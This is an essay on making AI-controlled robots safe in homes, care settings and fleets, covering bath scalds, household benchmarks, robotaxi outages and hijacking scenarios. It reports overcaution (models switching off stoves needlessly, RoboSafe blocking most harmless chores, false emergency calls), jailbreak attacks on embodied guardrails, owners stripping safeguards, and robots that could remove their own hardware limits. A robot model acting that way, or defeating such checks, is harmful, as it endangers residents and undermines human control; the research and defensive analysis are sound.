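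The article comes partly from inside the industry. Reletter, a newsletter directory, lists Rachman as an AI policy writer at Google DeepMind. Lemon, a professor at Heriot-Watt University, describes the piece on his website as written with the company's Responsible Frontier AI Research team. This is a reason to be careful with its timetable, which rests on a Google DeepMind director's guess that robots will be part of daily life in 5 to 10 years. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) calls the helpful, lifelike home robot "still mostly a pipe dream". But the bath is a good test case whoever proposed it, because only one of its dangers has a very good mechanical solution.

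### Capping the temperature of the bath

A robot asked for "toasty" water might make it too hot, either because it misjudges the word or because its temperature sensor is faulty. A thermostatic mixing valve removes most of that danger by blending hot and cold water before it reaches the tap. In a common design, a wax capsule expands as the blend warms and pushes a piston that narrows the hot inlet. If the cold supply fails, the valve shuts off the hot water too. The valve has no software and works the same way whether a nurse, a confused resident or a hijacked robot turns on the tap.

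Turning down the boiler would be simpler, but buildings have usually kept hot water at 60°C or more to stop *Legionella* bacteria from growing. *Preventable Burns from Domestic Tap Water* reports that water at that temperature can cause a deep burn in an adult after three seconds and destroy the full thickness of the skin after five. The other times in this table come from Moritz and Henriques's (1947) experiments on pigs and human volunteers.

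| Water temperature | Approximate time to a serious burn in an adult | Where this temperature occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 44°C | 6 hours | Upper limit for baths in British care homes |
| 48°C | 15 minutes or more | Upper limit for baths in new English homes |
| 55°C | 30 seconds | Typical tap without a valve in the Glasgow trial below |
| 60°C | 3 to 5 seconds | Usual storage temperature |

Hot water burns children faster than adults. England's building regulations limit bath water to 48°C. The Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace regulator, sets a limit of 44°C wherever vulnerable people could get their whole body into the water. American plumbing codes commonly use 120°F (49°C).

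The best evidence that the valves work in ordinary homes comes from a Glasgow trial that randomly assigned them to families with young children in social housing. Kendrick, Stewart and colleagues (2008) describe the design in *Randomised controlled trial of thermostatic mixer valves*, and the team published the results in 2011. Among 124 families, the median temperature at the bath's hot tap after a year was 46°C with a valve and 55°C without. By Moritz and Henriques' figures, that difference lengthens the time to a serious burn from about 30 seconds to an hour or more.

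The trial measured water temperature, not burns, and was far too small to show a fall in injuries. *Preventing childhood scalds within the home*, an overview of the research, found little evidence on whether prevention programmes reduce the number of scalds, but it cites an economic analysis in which fitting valves during bathroom refurbishment, together with safety education, saved £1.41 for every £1 spent.

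Families with a valve were also about 16 per cent less likely to say that they checked the temperature of every bath. Skipping the check is reasonable only while the valve works, and valves do fail. In *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital*, Hartley, McCarthy and Greenwood (2011) measured taps and showers that patients could use in an Adelaide hospital. Several were hot enough to scald, mostly in the oldest wing, and several mixing valves were faulty. A robot should therefore still measure the water every time before anyone gets in, which a busy nurse cannot always do.

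### The rest of the bathroom

The valve controls one source of heat. It does nothing about the other ways in which the same bath could kill the same resident.

| Danger | Fixed measure that helps | What the helper still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Scald from the tap | Mixing valve | Whether the resident finds the water comfortable |
| Scald from a kettle brought in to warm the bath | None at the tap | Whether to do it at all |
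| Drowning | Shower chair instead of a bath | Whether a resident with closed eyes is dozing or has fainted |
| Fall | Grab rails, non-slip floor, hoist | Whether the resident can stand safely today |
| Wrong medicine | Locked dispenser that releases one dose at a time | Whether the right person is taking it |
| Being left alone | Pull cord to call for help | Whether the resident wants privacy or needs company |

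A shower chair nearly eliminates the risk of drowning, but it does not give the resident the bath they asked for. A hoist prevents many falls, but someone has to decide when to use it, and a resident who can still get into the bath without help may resent it. A resident who has lost consciousness cannot use the pull cord.

The last row is difficult for a different reason: no particular movement causes the harm. A resident could be harmed because a robot left them alone in the bath to answer another call, even though it touched nobody and exceeded no limit. A rule against leaving residents alone in the bath would prevent this, but applying it to everyone would take away the privacy of those who can bathe safely by themselves.

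### Locks, gates and stoves

Other household hardening also works well against the one hazard it was designed for. Some of the strongest evidence is for child-resistant caps. Rodgers (1996) estimated that they had cut deaths of American children under five from prescription medicines by about 45 per cent. The cap works wherever the bottle is, as long as somebody has closed it.

Stair gates depend more on the people who use them. Kendrick and colleagues (2016) compared young children who had fallen on stairs with similar children who had not. The odds of a fall were about 2.5 times as high in homes with no gate as in homes with a closed one, and about three times as high where the gate was left open. The study was observational, so families who leave gates open may differ in other ways. Still, a robot that carries laundry upstairs all day will pass through the gate far more often than a parent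 does, so a self-closing gate would be a sensible purchase before the robot arrives.

There is less evidence on automatic stove shut-off. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that cooking is the leading cause of fires in American residential buildings. Norway has required stove guards in new homes since 2010, and American standards now require electric coil burners to limit their own temperature. A limit at the burner can keep a pan of oil from igniting without any information about who is cooking. A cut-off wired to the smoke alarm would be much less precise, because frying often sets off alarms and each one would interrupt the cooking.

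Each of these devices guards against a long-known hazard in a fixed place. Most are also designed to stop people who are small, confused or in a hurry. A humanoid robot with good hands can open a stair gate, unscrew a child-resistant cap and, unless the valve has a locked cover, make the bath water hotter. A locked medicine cupboard keeps out a robot only if the robot has no key, and a care home that wants it to fetch pills will be tempted to give it one. The dispenser is safer here because the robot can carry the cup without access to the stock.

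### Broken ribs and kitchen knives

A robot that could never exceed the contact-force limits for factory robots would be safe to stand next to, but it could not perform effective CPR. Resuscitation guidelines call for pressing an adult's chest down by 5 to 6 centimetres, 100 to 120 times a minute. These compressions frequently break ribs and often take 400 to 500 newtons, about three times what the factory limits allow on a trapped chest.

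With chest compressions, as with lifting a patient, something has to recognise when full force is needed. A care home resident may have signed an instruction refusing resuscitation, so compressions would be wrong even though the heart has stopped. The robot's cameras can't detect this because the instruction is in a file in the office.

A conventional device can make some judgements about context without a general-purpose AI. An automated defibrillator measures the heart's rhythm through pads on the chest and delivers a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. It makes this one life-or-death distinction with a sensor chosen for the purpose, and untrained bystanders use it safely. A robot could have a similar interlock that permitted full force only when a separate heart monitor found no pulse. Engineers can build such a device for each distinction important enough to justify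 the work, but a household involves thousands of smaller distinctions that do not justify it.

The danger a kitchen knife poses depends on where it is and who can reach it. On a chopping board it is a tool, but at the edge of the same counter it is a hazard if a toddler can reach it. While the toddler is asleep upstairs, it is harmless. A keep-out zone can stop the robot's arm from swinging a blade near the child, but it doesn't help once the robot has put the knife down and rolled away. The risk then depends on how far the child can reach and whether a door is open. A family could ban the robot from handling knives, and some should, but this would prevent it from making meals that require cutting.

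### Noticing a hazard and acting on it

In early tests, models made these judgements poorly. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) put language models in charge of a simulated household robot, and the best of nine systems refused only 10 per cent of the hazardous tasks. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 450 of the test's 750 tasks are hazardous, and systems carried out up to 69 per cent of the hazardous tasks that came with detailed instructions.

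Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested much newer models in November 2026. They built 91 simulated tabletop scenes in which a short instruction would cause harm, such as closing a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. Another 12 scenes asked for similar actions with nothing at risk. Twelve general-purpose models controlled a robot arm by choosing movements from camera images, and the simulator recorded whether the dangerous situation came about. The team also showed each model the same scenes and simply asked whether carrying out the instruction would be risky. These are six of the twelve:

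| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm | Completed the harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 91.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 8.3% |

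The best models have improved a great deal since 2024, even allowing for the difference between the tests. The gap between the first two columns of figures is more troubling. That gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the team asked the yes-or-no question only about dangerous instructions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100 per cent. Still, a model that recognises the danger when asked but then closes the door on the cat is failing to use that ability when it acts. In about half of the harmful runs, the model's written comments never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the pictures were living beings cut harm from 37.4 to 30.4 per cent across all twelve models.

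Qwen caused little harm because it could hardly do anything, and the same was true of most robot foundation models in the test. One of them, π0.5, caused harm in 19.0 per cent of runs. After the team trained it further on harmless demonstrations, it completed twice as many of the safe tasks, and its rate of harm rose to 34.6 per cent. A clumsy robot's good record is therefore little reassurance to families, because the next update may make the robot more capable and so more harmful.

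Results varied greatly with the type of hazard. The three models at the top of the table never burned or scalded a person or pet, but they often put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaning fluid beside food or within reach of a baby or kitten. GPT-6 Astra did so in 94.7 per cent of these scenes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 74.7 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0 per cent. In one case, Claude placed medicine next to a baby while taking care not to touch the baby.

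This failure is less alarming in a home with child-resistant caps, and here the two approaches complement each other best. The models are weakest at handling a slow, undramatic hazard that packaging engineers have worked on for half a century. The models are much better at keeping a hot pan away from a hand, which no lock or gate can do.

### What caution costs

A safety test also has to measure how much of the work the robot completes. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with 161 simulated chores containing 388 risks. Many of the risks appear only after the robot has started. For example, it may open a cupboard to fetch a plate for an apple and find the plate dirty. The robot gets credit for handling this risk only if it cleans the plate before putting the apple on it.

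Lu and colleagues tested each model with three prompts: one gave a general reminder to consider hazards, one told the model to list the hazards before planning, and one supplied the exact safety conditions. In each cell, the first figure is the share of tasks completed, and the second is the share completed safely.

| Model | General reminder | Told to list hazards first | Given the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
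| GPT-4o | 81.3% / 33.8% | 53.8% / 33.8% | 76.3% / 67.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% / 42.5% | 75.0% / 52.5% | 66.3% / 58.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3% / 38.8% | 56.3% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 66.3% |

Asking GPT-4o to think about hazards first lowered its task completion by more than 25 percentage points. The share of tasks it completed unsafely fell from 47.5 to 20.0 per cent, but the share it completed safely did not rise by even one point. Across all the models, the instruction lowered task completion by 9.4 points on average and raised the share of safety conditions met by 9.3.

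These models are now old, but the last column is probably still informative. GPT-4o completed twice as many tasks safely once it had the conditions, so its main weakness was in finding hazards rather than avoiding them. Someone who inspected the flat could write down many of the conditions in advance, but the list would cover only the hazards they thought of.

Safeguards do not have to make a robot less useful. *HomeGuard* (2026) describes a separate model that finds hazards in the scene and passes them to the robot's planner. On the same chores, this raised one small planner's completion rate from 61 to 74 per cent and its safe completion rate from 30 to 46 per cent. *SafeMind* (2025) likewise reports that adding safety modules reduced the number of long tasks left unfinished and increased refusals of dangerous tasks. The trade-off in IS-Bench may therefore be due more to a crude instruction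 than to caution itself. However, *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) found that robot models often broke safety rules during tasks they finished successfully, so completing more tasks does not guarantee safety.

A cautious robot can also do too much. In HomeLoop, a simulated robot shares a house with connected sensors, a stove and a water main. A smoke alarm may mean an overheating pan, a pan on fire, a resident frying food or a faulty sensor. OpenAI's Astra, the best of six models, passed 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. It typically switched off the stove about half a second after the alarm, before looking at any pictures, interrupting a resident who was cooking. Among all the failed runs, 42 involved a forbidden action and 16 involved a failure to act when required.

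In the simulation, an overheating pan catches fire 170 seconds after the alarm, which left time to check a camera before touching the stove or water. The models that did so took around 17 to 25 seconds, and even with their real thinking time added, the slowest typically needed less than two minutes. However, ElMallah and colleagues count both an interrupted dinner and a house fire as failed tasks, and many families would accept a few interrupted dinners to avoid a fire. Some models also made false calls to the emergency services, which are more serious than an interrupted dinner.

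ElMallah and colleagues also tested Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, in ten other simulated homes. It passed 42.0 per cent of the tasks, compared with 60.3 per cent for the same mix of tasks in the original house. In the original house it had let the resident cook undisturbed, but it switched off the stove in seven of the eight new homes where the team tried that task. A robot that behaves well in the home where it was tested may behave differently in one with another layout.

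### Private papers

A robot can cause harm without injuring anyone or exceeding a physical limit. In the demonstration described earlier, Claude photographed confidential papers with a robot's camera, and could have done so even with a force cap, a mixing valve and a motion filter in place.

In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that pictures taken by test versions of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media after contractors labelled them for AI training. iRobot, the maker, said that the robots were development models whose users had agreed to the recording. A robot with a long memory could also leak private data from that memory, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists among the risks of advanced robots.

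Consent is harder to obtain in a care home, where the management buys the robot and the residents live with it. A comment from the University of Oxford (2026) warns that such systems collect data on movement, speech, behaviour and health, sometimes without full transparency or a way to opt out. A relative could also use a robot to watch someone without their consent. The UK's Institution of Mechanical Engineers (IMechE) quotes a call to adapt industrial and medical robot standards for the home and to include privacy among the risks they cover.

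Fixed measures help here too. A resident can lock papers in a drawer and keep the bathroom door shut to a robot that doesn't need to go in. Limits on the machine could include a physical camera shutter, or a sensor that measures distance without recording images. But a robot that is helping someone out of the bath needs to see. When ElMallah and colleagues withheld images and gave the models only labels for objects and people's postures, Astra passed 9 tasks instead of 12, and Gemma 8 instead of 11. Astra called the emergency services for a resident who was asleep in bed. Processing images inside the robot and then deleting them would preserve more of their benefit than withholding them, provided that a model small enough to run there can do the job.

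### What would settle the question

Researchers could estimate how much harm fixed measures would prevent in care homes without deploying a robot. Care homes already report scalds, falls, choking and medication errors. Independent reviewers could examine a few thousand of these reports and judge whether a valve, lock, rail or cut-off available at the time would have prevented each incident. If such devices would have prevented nine in ten serious injuries, funding should go first to installing them. If the figure were three in ten, hardware could not compensate for a robot's poor judgement.

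The robots themselves need trials in real homes, with the rate of harm compared against human carers doing the same work. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot which acts as intended 99 per cent of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Most of those would be harmless, and the number that matters is how many reach a person. If a robot seriously injures somebody once in every N baths, the chance of seeing no injury in n baths is

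(1 − 1/N)ⁿ.

To be 95 per cent confident that the rate of serious injury is below one in 10,000 baths, a trial would need about 30,000 baths without one. A home with 40 residents who each bathe twice a week provides 4,160 baths a year, so eight such homes could complete the trial in a year. During the first trials, a carer would have to stay in the room and record every time they intervened, since a bath that was safe only because of the carer should not count as evidence that the robot is safe.

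## Hijacked and hostile machines, singly and in fleets

A carer who stays in the room can catch a care robot's mistakes but is little help against a hijacker, an abusive owner or an AI with the wrong goals, because in those cases nobody can trust the part of the machine that was meant to keep it safe. How much protection remains depends on how much of the machine the adversary controls. Guardrails are still an obstacle to someone who can only give the robot orders, but not to someone who controls its software.

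### Guardrails under attack

Developers tend to test a guardrail on cases they chose themselves, which makes rival guardrails hard to compare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, attached six of them in turn to the same simulated household robot. They gave the robot 300 harmful instructions covering ten kinds of hazard, such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and applied five known types of jailbreak. They also gave it 300 harmless chores, to see what the guardrails would block by mistake. These are the results for four of the six, with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions:

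| Guardrail | When it checks | Stepped in during attacks | Harm still happened | Blocked harmless chores | Time taken (no guardrail = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | – | 1 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | Before planning | 60.0% | 20.1% | 2.7% | About 1 |
| EMBGuard, text only | After planning | 62.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | About 1 |
| AgentSpec | Before each action | 19.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 1.03 |
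| RoboSafe | Before each action | 92.8% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 4.45 |

RoboSafe allowed the least harm, but it stepped in almost as often during harmless chores as during attacks. The robot finished 64.8 per cent of the harmless chores with no guardrail and 11.3 per cent with RoboSafe. Llama Guard was far better at telling attacks from harmless chores, but it missed two attacks in five.

The other two guardrails fell in between. MADRA, in which several language models debate each instruction, cut the rate of harm to 13.4 per cent, and RoboGuard cut it to 23.9 per cent. Both made the robot take nearly three times as long. RoboGuard had done much better in its developers' own tests, possibly because those covered fewer kinds of harm.

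Llama Guard, used as a guardrail to check finished plans, became worse at stopping attacks when it was shown the robot's camera picture. It missed 44.4 per cent of attacks with text alone and 66.1 per cent with the picture added. Its false alarms also fell, from 21.7 to 11.7 per cent, so the picture seems to have made it more lenient overall. Wang and colleagues suggest that a view full of ordinary household objects dilutes the warning signs in the instruction. This weakens the argument that safeguards in the AI are valuable because they can consider the scene.

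The time a check takes also matters. AgentSpec's simple rules added practically no delay, and checks by a single specialised model took between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds per chore. RoboSafe's took almost 23 seconds, which is tolerable when a robot is washing up but not when it has to react to a child. Another drawback of checking each action just before the robot performs it is that the robot may have carried out half the plan before the guardrail rejects a step.

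GPT-4o is now an old model, but the guardrails ranked in the same order when Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with another planner, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the ranking may also hold for newer planners.

All these figures are for an attacker who can write instructions but cannot alter the robot's model or software. Each guardrail is easy to add because it is a separate module that leaves the rest of the robot unchanged, but for the same reason an intruder who controls the software could easily remove it.

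### Checking who gave the order

An order can be wrong and still pass a safety check. Suppose a hospital robot is carrying medicine to nurse station 101, and false information leads its AI to choose station 103. The route is clear and the robot keeps to its speed limit, so a safety check would not stop it, but a patient at station 101 goes without the medicine. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* reports tests in which misleading text in a scene redirected camera-guided cars and drones, so a robot's surroundings are also an input that needs protection.

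Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, propose checking authority separately from safety. Their software turns the operator's request into a structured mission that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, and a time limit. The operator confirms the mission and signs it with a secret digital key. The AI may then propose any plan it likes, but a conventional program compares each action with the signed mission. The robot acts only if

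A ∧ S

is true, where A means that the action falls within the mission and S means that it passes a separate safety check.

Chepuri and Srivastava first tested eleven actions that were physically safe but unauthorised. The safety check alone let all eleven through. Adding the authority check blocked all of them, and the system still accepted all seven legitimate actions. They then ran 240 trials that tried to steer an AI planner away from its mission. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed an unauthorised action in 23 of its 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B did so in 86 of 120. AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 unauthorised proposals.

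The perfect score shows that the comparison works, but the result depends on a complete mission and accurate information from the robot. In an early run, AuthGuard-R wrongly let a robot return to base because the mission omitted the condition that the battery be low. It would also approve a delivery to the wrong room if the robot's location data were wrong. The trials used planned actions on a computer, not a moving robot.

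AuthGuard-R treats the AI as untrusted, so it should also restrain an AI with the wrong goals, as long as the AI cannot tamper with the check. It protects less against misuse by the owner, who holds the key and can sign a harmful mission. For high-risk actions, Chepuri and Srivastava would require signatures from several people. This requirement is practical in a hospital, where a second nurse is usually nearby, but less so in a flat with one occupant.

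### Taking the safeguards out

An owner who has the robot's model files can remove most agent-level safeguards. Further training can undo the safety training, and the owner can delete a constitution or leave out a guardrail because both are separate from the model.

Manufacturers can make tampering harder by keeping the model on their own servers, if the robot can tolerate the network delay, or by fitting electronics that run only software they have signed. These measures will stop most owners but are less reliable against someone who has the machine on a workbench and plenty of time.

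A robot's physical limits can also be removed, but this takes longer than altering its model. Someone has to open each robot, find the right part and replace it, whereas one altered model file will run on every robot of that type. A physical limit may therefore fail to stop a determined owner but still prevent that owner's method from spreading to thousands of machines.

A machine built to do harm has no safeguards from the start. To a victim, it may seem much like a commercial robot whose owner has removed its software safeguards, but the commercial robot is still limited by the body its manufacturer gave it. A floor cleaner without safeguards is still small and weak, which is the purpose of least functionality. The remaining defences against a purpose-built drone are nets and interceptors at the target, and controls on who can obtain the parts and explosives.

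### Why fleets fail together

One hijacked robot endangers the people near it. A fleet adds a further danger because its machines are so alike. If each of N machines fails independently with probability p, the probability that all of them fail at once is

pᴺ,

which soon becomes negligible. With p at one in a hundred, it is one in a million for just three machines. But if a single shared fault causes the failures, all N machines fail together with a probability close to p, however large N is.

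In a fleet of 829 taxis, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting stuck on a given evening, an average of 0.8 get stuck per evening, whether or not the failures are related. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that ten or more taxis get stuck on the same evening is about one in 50 million. If every failure has the same cause, all 829 get stuck together on one evening in a thousand, or about once every three years.

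The two fleets would average the same number of breakdowns per car. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the risk of a simultaneous failure from a crash rate per million miles, such as the one that makes Waymo's taxis look much safer than human drivers.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its driverless taxis operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Nobody had hijacked the cars, whose software was designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. But the software sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that the way was clear, and kept the car still until the worker replied.

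This mostly worked. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But from about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Such a queue can grow quickly, and each extra car on the road adds to it. If staff can answer 20 requests a minute and 26 arrive, 180 cars will be waiting after half an hour, and the next car to ask will stand still for nine minutes.

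Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm. By the end of the evening, its cars had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some for ordinary reasons such as congestion. The car drove on by itself after over 96 per cent of these stops, and somebody retrieved it after the others, which numbered as many as 64.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of what happened during the power cut. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher because its staff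 had to put more urgent work ahead of filing reports. It also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Stopping is a sensible safe state for one robotaxi that can't determine how to proceed, but it is much worse when many do it at once, because they block ambulances and buses. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that handles each car separately. Companies therefore need to choose a safe state for the fleet as well as for the single car.

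Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, which should help in the next power cut. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also take down the phone networks, and then no remote worker could answer the cars' requests.

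### One update for every car

One update can repair a whole fleet of identical machines. Waymo relied on this when its cars began passing stopped school buses. The cars would slow down or stop for a bus, then drive on while its red lights were still flashing. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* traces the fault to software released from 20 August 2025 onwards.

NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo that October after a single incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had probably happened already. The inference is sound because the cars run the same program, whereas one human driver ignoring a school bus is weak evidence about what the next driver will do.

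Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) counts 3,067 cars in the recall. Garages could not have repaired that many cars so quickly. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

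A year later, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, and it opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of cars under review at 2,895. The faulty software had been on the road for about three months before the update, and nearly a year passed between the update and the inquiry. If the update had changed nothing and the incidents came at a steady rate, about four-fifths of them would have fallen after it. NHTSA's finding is therefore compatible with a useless repair or a partly successful one, and its notice does not give the counts that would show which. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March 2026.

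The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents, describes one incident that better driving software might not have prevented. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Updating the software in 3,067 cars does not stop remote workers from giving wrong answers. In San Francisco, too, the weak point was the remote staff that all the cars shared.

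An attacker can corrupt a fleet through the same update system that can repair it overnight. Vermeer and colleagues suggested accepting updates only over a wire, which would slow down both hijackers and repairs. Trying an update on a few cars first is a good defence against honest mistakes, but a hijacker who controls the update system has no reason to do this.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research lab for the safety of AI-controlled machines, describe a similar dilemma about shutting robots down. Stopping a fleet without a permanent connection could mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and private homes one by one, but a permanent connection leaves every robot constantly exposed to attack.

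### RAND's port scenario

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND imagine an adversary hijacking many kinds of machine at once around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to the area's hundreds of oil and gas tanks. Other driverless vehicles block the highways and keep the emergency services out, while driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of America's container shipping capacity. The scenario is a warning, and RAND does not estimate how likely it is.

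Barriers would help with some parts of the scenario and not with others:

| Part of the scenario | What barriers could do | What would still be needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles carry explosives to the tanks | Hold the vehicles well back from the tanks | Control of explosives, fire protection |
| Drones attack the tanks | Catch small drones in nets or screens | Interception of large drones |
| Robots enter the site on foot | Delay them with fences and locked gates | Guards who respond in time |
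| Driverless vehicles block the highways | Almost nothing | A way to move the vehicles by hand, tow trucks |
| Locomotives block the railway | Almost nothing | Crews who can take manual control |

The tanks are good candidates for hardening because they are valuable, dangerous and fixed in place. An attacker would also have to obtain the explosives, and existing controls on their sale and storage apply whether a person or a machine is driving.

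Bollards keep vehicles out of places they should not enter, so they don't help when hijacked vehicles block roads they are allowed to use. An emergency stop would only complete the blockade, because these vehicles do harm by standing still. San Francisco had a small version of this problem with no attacker involved, and its firefighters solved it by moving the cars themselves.

The scenario also requires many things to go wrong at once. Taxis from one company share software, but cars, drones and locomotives come from different manufacturers and have less in common. Vermeer and colleagues suppose that a hostile state or a rogue AI could find a weakness that many of these machines share. An adversary seems more likely to manage only part of the attack, though even blocking the roads around one port with one company's vehicles would be serious.

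### Intruders that open doors

Designers of many barriers assume that an intruder will not try to open them. A crash test measures what happens when a lorry hits a gate, but a humanoid robot might walk up to the gate and open it. Burglary standards for security doors are a better guide. They rate how many minutes a door resists a person with particular tools, and the owner relies on somebody noticing in that time. Such a door would delay a robot too, but a robot does not get tired or frightened, so the alarm and the response matter more.

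A hotel that wants robots to deliver towels has to let them call the lift and open the doors between corridors. An attacker who takes over the building's network may then be able to open the same doors for a hijacked machine, or for every machine in the building. A steel gate that opens on a network command therefore needs the same protection as a networked bollard.

Buildings may also lose obstacles that nobody thought of as defences. Alt and colleagues note that when machines take over most of the physical work in an industry, people redesign the space to suit them, as they already have in warehouses and ports. Their main concern is that people will become dependent on the machines, but the same changes could also make it easier for a hijacked robot to move around. A flight of steps stops a robot on wheels, and a round doorknob defeats a simple gripper. Ramps and automatic doors remove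 both obstacles, but they also help people who use wheelchairs, so putting the steps back would be a poor solution. Architects could instead decide which few doors need to keep machines out and leave the others easy to open.

### Robots that work on themselves

The hostile-controller test in the first section relied on the assumption that the controller could not rewire the machine, which Alt and colleagues question. They argue that a robot with skilled hands might remove the hardware that limits it, since it can reach parts of its own body. In the extreme case, robots could build other robots. If so, the AI could change the limits built into the machine.

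Alt and colleagues offer this as an intuition about advanced systems and do not claim that any robot has done it. Today's robots still fail at some simple tasks in controlled tests, and replacing a sealed circuit in their own shoulder would be harder. The argument will deserve more weight if companies start using robots to repair other robots. A repair robot would have the tools, spare parts and access, and two robots could work on each other.

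Designers can prepare for this cheaply by placing the safety circuit where the robot's own hands cannot reach it and using a brake that engages whenever the circuit's signal stops. Removing the circuit would then stop the robot. Such a brake suits an arm on a bench better than a humanoid, which might fall over. Designers can also use weak motors, which the robot would have to replace to exert more force. None of these measures would stop a group of capable robots with a bad goal in a workshop with no people around, so factories that build or repair robots should keep human inspectors.

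### Locks, manual stops and mixed fleets

Mechanical locks are some of the best protection against a hijacked fleet. Nobody can hack them remotely, and a robot without the key has to break or pick them. They are inconvenient because a person has to let delivery robots in, so they suit a pharmacy store or a plant room but not every corridor.

A manual stop on the machine itself works when the network is down or under an attacker's control. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals on a car that is in their way, then speak to the company through the car, and finally take control and move it. This is slow, but the last step needs only a person and a set of controls. New taxis without a steering wheel will need some other manual control for moving them. The manufacturer also has to restrict who can use it, since a control that worked for any passer-by would make the car easier to steal.

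Separate zones limit how many machines can reach the same people. If a hijacker takes over 200 robots spread evenly across ten locked zones in a hospital, only about 20 can reach any one ward. Signed missions limit an attack in a similar way in software. AuthGuard-R ties each mission to one robot, so copying an order to the other 199 has no effect unless the attacker has also stolen the signing key.

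Buying from several suppliers reduces the chance of losing everything at once. Suppose that each supplier's robots have a probability p of a fault that disables all of them. With one supplier, the whole fleet fails with probability p. With two unrelated suppliers, each providing half the fleet, it fails with probability p², while the probability that at least half of it fails is

1 − (1 − p)² ≈ 2p.

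Suppose each supplier's robots have a 1 per cent chance of all failing together, independently of any other supplier's. Splitting a fleet equally between two suppliers cuts the risk of total failure from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, but raises the risk of losing at least half the robots to about 2 per cent. A hospital that can manage with half its delivery robots should accept that trade-off. Adding a second supplier is a bad choice where a single hostile robot could do the damage, because it gives the attacker another product to search for weaknesses.

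The calculation also assumes that the suppliers are unrelated. Two companies may sell different robots that run the same robot foundation model, use the same chip or send queries to the same remote support centre. A buyer who wants the benefit of a mixed fleet has to ask which model, chip and support centre each robot uses, as well as which company sells it.
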